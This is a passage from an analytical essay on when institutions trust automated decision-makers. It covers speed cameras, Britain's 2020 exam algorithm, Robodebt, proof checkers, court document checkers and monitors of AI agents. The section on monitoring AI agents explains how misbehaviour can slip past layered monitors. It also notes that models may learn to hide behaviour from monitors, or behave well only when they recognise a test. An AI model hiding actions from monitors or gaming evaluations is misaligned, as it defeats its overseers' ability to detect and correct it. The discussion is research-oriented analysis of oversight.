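| Someone answerable | 2, the tournament | 2, the lender | 1, the doctor but rarely the maker | 0, nobody answers for a score | 1, the company, mostly on its own terms |
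| Subtotal, out of 14 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Displaced staff weak or willing | 2, line judges | 2, clerks | 0, doctors choose their tools | 0, judges write their own rules | 2, contractors |
| Too many decisions for people | 0, people managed for 147 years | 1, people were slow and costly | 1, radiologists are scarce | 0, cases can wait | 2, billions a day |
| Subtotal, out of 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

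Line calls represent sport here, but a football foul would score much lower. The two subtotals are worth keeping separate. Diagnosis (7) and removed posts (8) have similar totals, but doctors can keep a program out, while a platform can install any program it likes and then face its users' complaints.

Judging by the five fields, an institution tends to install the machine when the second subtotal is at least 2. People then accept it quietly if the first subtotal is 10 or more, protest if it is below 5, and argue about it in between. The conditions came from these fields, so the rule was bound to fit them, and applying it to other cases is a fairer test.

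| Condition | Speed camera | 2020 exam grades | Robodebt | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rule survives exact application | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Little call for personal treatment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Distrust of the human alternative | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hearing and reasons, or no need for them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Consent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Someone answerable | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
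| Subtotal, out of 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Displaced staff weak or willing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Too many decisions for people | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Subtotal, out of 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Prediction | Installed, then disputed | Installed, then protest | Installed, then protest | Installed and quietly accepted |

### Speed cameras

A speed camera measures a passing car's speed and photographs its number plate, and the police send a notice. In England and Wales the driver can usually pay a fixed penalty or take a retraining course, or can ask for a court hearing instead. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) counts 2,536,194 speeding offences there in 2024, excluding London's main police force. Cameras detected 98% of them, or about 6,800 a day. Only 12% of all motoring offences in the release went to court, and some of those drivers had ignored the notice, so most people comply.

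Many drivers still think speed cameras are unfair. The speed limit, like the strike zone, has a written version and an applied one. In RAC's *Excessive speeding now commonplace on UK roads*, 58% of drivers admit to going above 70 mph on motorways at least occasionally, and 55% believe that road users think it acceptable to break the limit. *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 study in which British drivers objected to the cameras even though cameras treat everyone alike. The drivers preferred police officers, who could listen and consider the circumstances. Truelove and colleagues also surveyed 292 drivers about newer cameras that use AI to spot people holding phones. These drivers rated police officers as fairer, especially at listening and being polite, though the differences were small to moderate.

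The list is therefore about right for England, but Ontario is harder to explain. More than 40 municipalities there had installed over 700 cameras since 2019, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. Researchers at a Toronto children's hospital found that the cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles in urban school zones by 45% (CP24's *Speed enforcement cameras officially banned across Ontario* (2025)). In a March 2025 survey of 1,500 drivers, 73% supported cameras near schools and community centres (AutoTrader's *CAA Survey Shows 73% of Ontarians Support Speed Cameras* (2025)).

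Then vandals cut down 17 Toronto cameras in two days, and the premier, Doug Ford, began to campaign against the cameras in earnest. CHCH's *Ontario speed cameras to soon be removed after bill passes* reports that the provincial legislature banned them in October 2025 without public hearings and against the advice of the police chiefs' association. In Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025), 49% of Ontarians called the ban the wrong move and 38% the right one, with supporters of Ford's party in favour. *Do Perceptions of Speeding Act as a Barrier to Automated Speed Enforcement* (Delbosc, Muir and colleagues, 2025) reports that speed cameras are also unused or illegal in 25 American states. The cameras are much the same in all these places, and the list can predict that people will argue over them but not which side will win.

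### Britain's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to be generous, so it used a model to calculate each school's spread of grades. The model relied mainly on the school's past results, adjusted for how well its students had done in earlier exams. Students then received grades in rank order.

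Suppose 20 students at a school take history, and the model allows two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teacher thinks five students deserve an A, the third, fourth and fifth in the ranking get a B, regardless of their own work. In very small classes the model used the teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes.

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes (2020). Under the teachers' grades, 37.7% would have been A or A*, compared with 27.6% under the model. The government defended the results in the Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) by saying that 96% of grades were the same as the teacher's or one grade away. This did little to reassure students, since a university offer can depend on a single grade.

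People also disagreed about who lost most. *A-level results 2020* (Carr, 2020) reports that poorer students' grades fell more than better-off students' grades. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across groups, with better-off students losing more at the top grades and poorer students losing more lower down. Students protested in the streets. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government gave every student the higher of the two grades.

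The list of factors correctly predicted a protest. No one can establish what a student would have scored in an exam that never took place, and a grade is supposed to reward the student's own work. Ofqual's consultation had drawn over 12,000 responses, but that did not amount to consent from the students. Ofqual also planned for appeals, and its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) later concluded that they had been essential for students whom the model might fit badly.

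### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, says that when a person's reported earnings didn't match the tax records, it calculated some debts by averaging the taxed income across fortnights.

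Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and receives the full A$500 each time. She then stops claiming and works the other 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 each. The agency averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that figure she should have received only A$50 a fortnight while unemployed, so the agency asks for A$450 × 13, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. She then has to prove this, perhaps with payslips several years old.

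The agency raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly struck down income averaging in individual cases while the scheme continued.

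The pilot began in early 2015. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero. A royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

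The list correctly predicts that the agency could install the scheme and that people would protest, but not that the scheme would last about three years beyond the first wave of criticism. The exam model, which had the same first subtotal, lasted four days.

### Proof checkers in mathematics

A proof checker such as Lean tests whether a mathematical proof is valid. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, the author writes them as 2k and 2m, and the kernel confirms that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). If a step fails, the author can see which one. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended, so people still have to read the definitions.

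In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. After years of review, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that translated the whole proof into a form software could check, finishing in 2014. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked for volunteers to check one of his own proofs, which he was not quite sure about. They completed the check in 2022 using the proof assistant Lean.

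Mathematicians have seldom disputed the verdicts of proof-checking software, as the list of factors would lead us to expect. Some object that a checked proof may leave nobody understanding why the theorem is true, but that objection is about the purpose of proofs, not whether the verdicts are correct. The list is less useful for explaining how quickly mathematicians adopted the software. For decades few used it, mostly because translating a proof into a form it could check took far more work than writing the proof. Effort also held back the antibiotic program MYCIN, so it probably belongs on the list.

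### How institutions lose acceptance

Errors seem to do more damage when people can see them and know who was hurt. Every A-level student got their grades on the same morning, and many knew or could guess what their teachers had predicted. Robodebt's letters arrived over several years, and each recipient saw only their own. Many couldn't easily tell that the agency had made the mistake, and some couldn't reply because of disability or distress.

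The errors of some English speed cameras were even harder to see. On certain motorways the limit changes with the traffic, and a slight delay between the camera and the sign meant that the system sometimes judged drivers by a limit that had only just changed or no longer applied. A driver's speed is easy to check, but few drivers would think to check when the sign changed. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement from December 2025, Lightwood reported about 2,650 such cases in some 6 million activations since 2021. The highways agency told ministers of the fault after a driver challenged a speeding offence on the M5.

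The government promised to refund fines and remove penalty points. Police chiefs told forces to drop every pending case from the affected cameras, whether or not the fault had touched it, so tens of thousands of drivers no longer had to take a course. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes an official review that found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner. In November 2026, after tests found a second possible fault, the Home Office withdrew its approval from that type of camera, but police can still use other types. Ireland also kept its cameras after cancelling more than 2,700 speeding offences over faults in two of them (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*).

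Being able to reverse errors can make it easier for an institution to keep an automated system or to drop it. Refunds let a government admit that a camera was wrong and keep using cameras. In 2020, however, ministers could drop the exam model in a single announcement because the teachers' grades were already on file. Cancelling a debt also doesn't undo the months a person spent believing they owed it, and the royal commission found that the debt scheme had traumatised people.

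Wimbledon's missed calls were public and hurt a named player, yet the club kept the system, perhaps because it could fix the fault. The exam model and Robodebt caused harm while working as designed, so fixing the problem would have meant abandoning the method.

### Few cases, and scores given afterwards

Nine cases are too few to test nine conditions, because anyone free to choose the weight of each condition could make the scores reproduce almost any ranking of the cases. Using equal weights removes that freedom, but the only argument for them is simplicity.

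Anyone who scores these cases today also knows how they ended. Robodebt gets 0 for its rule because averaging replaced the legal test. An official scoring it in 2015 might have said that tax records made the answer checkable, that the rule on fortnightly income was exact, and that a government department would answer for mistakes. That would have raised its score from 2 to 7 out of 14 and changed the prediction from a protest to some argument. In a better test, scorers would write down their predictions for decisions that institutions have not yet automated.

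The conditions also tend to occur together. A criminal sentence fails nearly all of them, so it can't show which ones matter. Studies of speed cameras that change one condition at a time are more useful. Truelove and colleagues cite a large Australian experiment in which some drivers received a speeding notice written to show respect and explain the reasons for enforcement. Over the next year, those over 25 were 11% less likely to speed again. This suggests that reasons matter, though the experiment measured obedience, not opinions. In a survey of 1,168 Australian drivers, *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* found that people thought visible cameras fairer than hidden ones. Streetsblog NYC's *Support for camera enforcement increases when put in racial justice context* (2022) describes a study in which Americans became more supportive of cameras after reading about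 the dangers that police stops pose to people of colour, which is fairly direct evidence for distrust of the human alternative as a factor.

### Is it only power, or only habit?

A sceptic could argue that power, not the listed factors, decides everything. Judges and doctors kept their discretion while loan clerks lost theirs, much as Porter would expect. Robodebt lasted for years against people on benefits, while the exam model was dropped within days after opposition from students backed by parents, teachers and universities. The Conversation credits the remedy for Robodebt's victims to activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid, which gave the victims the power they lacked. In Ontario, the ban had more opponents than supporters, but the government was on the supporters' side.

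Power explains well who can install a machine and how long an unpopular one survives, but not as well why people object in the first place. Nobody forced proof checkers on mathematicians, and many of the top tennis players, who could have caused a tournament serious trouble, liked electronic line calling. The account also risks becoming circular if the only evidence that a group has power is that it got its way.

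The other rival account is that people get used to anything. Tennis let players challenge line calls for years before it fully automated them, and aversion to AI in consumer experiments has faded. Ontario's drivers also adapted to speed cameras. RED FM's *CAA survey finds 73% of Ontarians support speed cameras* (2025) reports that 52% said they kept to a safe speed after passing a camera, up from 44% in 2023.

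But Ontario's drivers had lived with the cameras for six years when the province banned them, and British drivers were still complaining in 2008 about cameras introduced in the early 1990s. Familiarity did not protect the exam model either. Tes points out that exam grades already had to fit a national distribution, and only the separate distribution for each school was new in 2020. The experiments in which people lost confidence in a model after watching it make mistakes suggest why time alone isn't enough. Exposure helps a machine when people can see that it has a good record, but each year of Robodebt gave its critics more to complain about.

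Abiri uses "familiarity" in another sense, to mean that rules and reasons come in a form the community already finds credible. That seems closer to what happened in tennis, where players already knew the rule and had an umpire who could be overruled. Robodebt also replaced a familiar process, in which officials had to establish a debt before collecting it, with one in which people had to disprove the debt.

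## Where AI overseers and AI decision-makers are likely to be trusted first

Cases whose outcomes are still unknown would test the nine conditions more fairly. AI overseers and AI decision-makers provide many such cases, because institutions have only begun to install them. An AI overseer checks decisions made by people or other AI systems, and can flag, block or overrule them. An AI decision-maker's output is the decision unless someone appeals. Hawk-Eye was an overseer while players could use it to dispute calls, and became a decision-maker when it replaced the line judges.

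AI overseers are likely to be trusted before AI decision-makers. When an overseer misses a mistake, people mostly blame whoever made it, and professionals still do their own work. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees in public health and welfare occasionally used AI for brainstorming but believed in "authoring everything I write myself". A program that only checks the result doesn't threaten that.

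The table shows how three examples score on the same checklist. The first is a program that checks debt collectors' court papers for missing evidence. The second monitors a company's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The third is a hypothetical AI judge that decides contested small claims, whether or not both sides agree to it.

| Condition | Checker of court papers | Monitor of AI agents | AI judge for small claims |
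|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | 2, a document is there or not | 1, staff can confirm an alarm but not a silence | 0, often no agreed answer |
| Rule survives exact application | 2 | 1, context decides what an agent may do | 1 |
| Little call for personal treatment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Distrust of the human alternative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hearing and reasons, or no need for them | 2, it cites the page | 2 | 1 |
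| Consent | 1, collectors choose to sue | 1, the company chose it but the public did not | 0 |
| Someone answerable | 1, the court but not the maker | 1, the company, on its own terms | 0 |
| Subtotal, out of 14 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Displaced staff weak or willing | 2 | 2 | 0, judges write their own rules |
| Too many decisions for people | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Subtotal, out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If these scores are right, courts would install the checker and people would accept it with little argument, companies would install the monitor and people would argue about it, and courts would keep the AI judge out. The monitor's score of 9 is the least reliable. It automatically gets four points for the hearing and personal treatment conditions, because few people think an AI agent is owed either. Without those two conditions, it scores 5 out of 10.

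### Umpires under review

The best evidence on how people behave under an AI overseer comes from tennis. Almog and colleagues compared officials' calls in 109 matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 matches with it. They used the tour's challenge records to identify the calls Hawk-Eye had overturned, and watched videos of 43 matches to check that they had matched the records to the right points.

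Under review, officials made 8% fewer mistakes on balls landing within 100 mm of a line, a drop of 1.1 percentage points from 13.9%. That drop could be chance, because the estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points after controlling for factors such as ball speed and the score. The change is much clearer on balls that landed out by up to 20 mm, where officials made 34% more mistakes, an increase of 8.5 points.

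After Hawk-Eye review was introduced, the share of balls within 20 mm of the line that tennis officials called in rose from 42.8% to 49%. A wrong "out" call had become the more embarrassing mistake, because it stopped the rally and a successful challenge could not restart it. The officials seem to have learned this gradually, since the shift took more than a year to appear in full. Fear for their careers probably had little to do with the change, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them in those years.

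The published figures imply that, before review, officials called "out" about 40% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm in, and called "in" about 25% of those that landed up to 20 mm out. Under review, the two rates were about 36% and 34%. So the officials had leaned towards "out", and review roughly removed that lean. It did not make them better at seeing these balls, and the total share they called wrongly stayed about the same or rose slightly.

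Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) separates serves from other shots. The mistake rate rose by 22.9% on close serves and fell modestly on other close shots. The researchers suggest that officials were already watching serves as closely as they could, so review could change only which way they leaned, whereas they could still pay more attention to slower shots.

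Almog and colleagues estimate that review made officials care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. In a simplified version of their model, an official who minds both mistakes equally should call a ball in whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be in. If a wrong "out" call becomes 1.37 times as bad as a wrong "in" call, the cutoff falls to 1 ÷ 2.37, or about 42%. The official should now call "in" on a ball that looks 45% likely to be in, even though they see it no differently than before.

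Only 556 of the study's bounces from before review were within 20 mm of a line. The study also compares earlier tournaments with later ones, without a group that stayed unreviewed throughout, so some other change between 2005 and 2008 might explain the results. But the training and the pool of officials stayed much the same, and it's hard to think of another cause that would make officials worse on one side of a line and better on the other.

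### What a reviewed professional will do

Tennis was lucky that its officials shifted towards wrongly calling balls "in", because the machine could fully correct that mistake. A player who challenged such a call won the point. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions were "way better" with the machine than before.

There is no reason to expect the same luck elsewhere. David Almog, another of the researchers, gives the example of a bail judge who might release fewer people if an algorithm could overrule decisions to free defendants. Suppose the judge thinks jailing a harmless person is as bad as freeing a dangerous one, and so jails anyone more than 50% likely to offend. If the embarrassment of being overruled makes a wrongful release twice as bad, the cutoff falls to 33%. The judge now also jails everyone between 33% and 50%, most of whom would not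 have offended.

An overseer that looks for only one kind of mistake will tend to produce more of the other. A program that searches for overpaid insurance claims gives staff a reason to refuse valid ones, and one that looks only for missed tumours gives radiologists a reason to recall healthy women. The remedy is to review a sample of decisions in both directions, including those that nobody would appeal. This is hard in bail cases, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

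Professionals' fear of blame also matters. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation shielded them from blame, whereas review in tennis put more pressure on umpires. Almog and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether people react to an AI reviewer as they would to a human one. They add that AI can make review affordable where human reviewers would cost too much, so the question will matter to many workers besides umpires.

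Employers may prefer an AI that oversees people to one that advises them, because people often use advice badly. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer mentioned by Almog and colleagues, category managers can suggest discounts based on their knowledge of trends. Their good suggestions helped, but the bad ones cancelled out the benefit. Researchers found that an algorithm could recover it by predicting and blocking the bad suggestions. A retailer can impose such an algorithm on its managers, whereas a court or hospital would have to persuade the people it wanted to overrule.

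### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued, made because the other side never responded. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The company suing is often a debt buyer, which bought the unpaid debt from the original lender. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. They spend an average of four minutes on each request, which they must check against more than a dozen legal requirements.

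*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a defect should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. If 4% of 30,000 judgments a year should never have been granted, 1,200 people a year may lose part of their wages over claims that should have failed.

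The team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, a program that turns the filings into text and finds the pages relevant to each requirement. A language model picks out quotations from those pages, and the program discards any quotation it cannot find in the original file. The model then writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotations. The reviewer can open the highlighted page to check them.

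To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave the program to some of them at random. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Three research assistants judged every requirement, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The researchers compared 204 case reviews done with the program to 204 done without it.

| | Students alone | Program alone | Students with the program |
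|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Errors on the balance owed | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Errors on the debtor's address | 15% | 11% | 8% |

On average, students with the program were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The program helped most when the answer was somewhere in a long file but easy to confirm once found. When students compared the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint, they were 24% faster with the program but hardly more accurate overall.

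In earlier research, people working with AI have tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Here, students using the program did slightly better than the program alone on six of the seven requirements. The difference was too small to be sure of, but the citations probably helped, since they let a reviewer check a recommendation in seconds. Students using the program caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some on points that unaided students got right.

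The evidence on the worst defects is thin. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students without the program rejected eight of these, and students with it rejected nine. The difference was much larger for inflated awards, where students with the program caught 17 of 18 and students without it caught 11. But students with the program also rejected slightly more of the sound requests.

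Court staff know the work far better than students on their first day, but the students had a checklist and more time, and they were much stricter than the court. In the audit, the court had rejected none of 92 requests, even though six had disqualifying defects. The program might therefore help more in the courthouse than in the experiment, unless staff with four minutes per case simply copy its answers. It also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed.

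The researchers measured the program's accuracy and didn't test whether people would accept it, but it's hard to see who would protest. Debtors, most of whom never appear in court, gain from the check. When the team replaced defendants' names with names typical of different races and genders, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Debt buyers would lose money on every defect the program found, but they would have little basis for objecting when a court notices a missing document. Some may respond by using AI to file more cases, which would give the court more reason to want the program.

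### Machines that watch machines

AI companies now let agents write code and run experiments internally, and nobody could read everything they do. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors have become the main oversight of such agents. They work on Apollo Research's outside evaluations of AI companies, so they have an interest in stressing the monitors' weaknesses, but OpenAI also describes automated monitoring as central to its oversight.

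OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, small programs that check signals inside the model for signs of trouble. Above them are a language-model reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

An invented example shows why a company would use several layers. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day and ten are seriously out of bounds. The probes flag nine of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless actions, or about 10,000. The model-based reviewer clears 99% of the flagged harmless actions but also wrongly clears one of the nine bad ones. The investigating agent then clears 90 of the remaining 100 harmless actions. Staff have 18 alerts to read, and eight are real. No person could have reviewed a million actions a day, but staff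 never see the two bad actions that the early layers missed.

AI monitors are hard to trust because staff can investigate an alarm, but silence may mean either that nothing happened or that the monitor missed it. Tennis didn't have this problem because Hawk-Eye recorded every bounce, including those that nobody challenged. OpenAI partly makes up for this by testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing samples of current traffic, and having people try to beat the system. These tests work best for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already thought of.

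Agents may also adapt to review, as umpires did. If a company trains a model to stop setting off the monitor, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses whether models can tell when they are being tested, since a model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised it as one.

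### Why people from outside are still needed

AI companies have begun inviting human assessors into their offices, even though machines do the monitoring. One reason is that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note. The monitor may then share the blind spots of the agent it watches, and adding another from the same family would not help much.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a different reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be accountable to the public for its decisions, but publishing some of the relevant information would help malicious users or rival companies. So it shows that information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The company says these evaluators must be independent, which rules out owning its shares, and must have expertise, including knowledge of how tests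 can mislead.

Public distrust probably mattered too. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August, which sharpened calls for independent checks. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It gave up any right to block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

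Porter's theory would lead us to expect a distrusted company to adopt an explicit rule and publish the number. But there is no agreed measurement that shows an AI system is safe, so the companies have instead turned to people whose judgment the public might trust more than theirs. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, seems to want both judgment and measurement. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

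METR, an outside reviewer, has already disagreed with Anthropic about how to interpret the company's own evidence, which no monitor could have done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

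Readers can't check METR's judgment for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written a few weeks earlier, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing from it, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. The later assessment is better informed because METR had more access, but the public has to take more of it on trust.

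Six outside reviewers can't watch a company's AI agents themselves, but they can examine whether the monitors cover everything, how the company tests them, and how it responds to alarms. They can also refuse to endorse the result, and they can lose their reputations if they are wrong, so someone outside the company is answerable for the arrangement.

### A forecast, with what would refute it

This forecast defines trust in a way that can be checked later. An institution trusts an AI overseer when it lets through anything the overseer doesn't flag without having a person read it, and it trusts an AI decision-maker when decisions stand without a person approving each one. The forecast counts a system as trusted only if this also continues for two years without sustained protest from the people affected. Automated consumer loan decisions and line calls in sports already meet this definition,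 so the table covers only newer uses.

| Rank | Task | Reason for the rank | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking documents against explicit requirements, as with debt claims | Staff are overloaded and can confirm an error in seconds | Courts that try such checkers mostly abandon them, or still reread every unflagged file |
| 2 | Monitoring AI agents | No one could read all the traffic, but outsiders doubt the companies | After a serious miss, regulators make people approve agents' actions one by one |
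| 3 | Approving routine requests, such as renewing a prescription | The applicant gets what they asked for | Wrong approvals cause protests, or more states require a doctor to approve as well as refuse |
| 4 | Settling disputes when both sides choose it | Consent screens out objectors, but also keeps numbers low | Few parties opt in, or many losers go to court to overturn awards |
| 5 | Overruling doctors on facts, such as a dangerous dose | The answer is often checkable, but doctors control the tools | Hospitals routinely let AI overrule doctors before AI approvals become common |
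| 6 | Refusing medical care or public benefits | The loser notices at once and suspects the institution's motives | Insurers or agencies refuse people without human review and few object |
| 7 | Deciding contested criminal cases | Defendants expect a hearing and judges write the rules | Any court lets an AI pass a contested sentence without a judge's approval, and defendants accept it |

The overall ranking is wrong if tasks near the bottom meet the definition before tasks near the top. The end of 2030 seems a reasonable date to check, though tasks 6 and 7 may not have met the definition by then.

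Monitors of AI agents already meet half of the definition, because companies let unflagged actions go through. They rank below document checkers because they do worse on the other half. When a monitor misses something, the harm may fall on strangers, who never agreed to the arrangement and have no reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

The order of the middle ranks is the least certain. AI arbitration ranks above AI that overrules doctors mainly because consent is easier to get from two companies than from a profession. A series of lawsuits could reverse that order. If courts began to hold hospitals liable for ignoring an AI's correct warning about a dangerous dose, hospitals would quickly install AI overseers, and doctors might welcome the protection.

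It is hard to say whether AI will be trusted early to assess job applications. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, respondents rated the human assessor much higher than the automated one. But Almog and colleagues cite a field study in which women were more likely to finish a job application when AI would review it. Applicants who expect a human to be prejudiced may trust a machine early, while others applying for the same job object to it.

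Better models will help most with ranks 3 to 5, where doubts about accuracy are a large part of the obstacle. They will help least with ranks 6 and 7. A person who has lost a benefit wants a chance to reply and assurance that whoever made the decision had no incentive to save money by ruling against them.

The forecast is inferred from other fields. The experiments by Bambauer and Risch, Chen and colleagues, and others measured how people react to machines that decide or advise. People might resent constant checking by a machine as much as they resent its decisions. A cheap first test would be a survey that described the same AI as a checker to some people and as a judge to others.

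### Where trust would be deserved

An institution has good grounds to trust an overseer when someone independent has measured what it misses and people can still correct the misses. By that standard, courts don't yet have good grounds to let files go through unread when the document checkers at the top of the list haven't flagged them. Even with the program's help, the Los Angeles students missed three of the six defects in the record of who had owned the debt and seven of the 19 defects concerning the debtor's address. People do worse without the checkers, which is enough to justify using them in court to assist human readers, but not to justify letting them work alone.

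Monitors of AI agents are likely to be trusted more than they deserve, because people don't complain about errors they can't see. A company could earn that trust by letting outsiders plant misbehaviour that its monitoring team has not seen before, and publishing the share the monitors caught. It would need to repeat the test regularly, since both the agents and the monitors change every few months.

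Some AI overseers would deserve trust long before any institution adopted them. For example, a program could check every claim that a health insurer refused against the policy and the patient's records, and flag the refusals that look wrong. Most patients never appeal, so this would reach far more of them than the present system does. Its findings could often be checked, and patients could only gain. But the insurer would have to pay for the program and then for the treatments it had wrongly refused, so it has little reason to want one unless a regulator requires it.

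AI decision-makers can also gain trust early if a person signs off on their decisions. In experiments, even a brief human review made automated court decisions seem as fair as human ones to most participants. A court or insurer could therefore move a task from the bottom of the list to the top without improving the AI. That would be human-washing, so the forecast counts only decisions that take effect without a person's approval.
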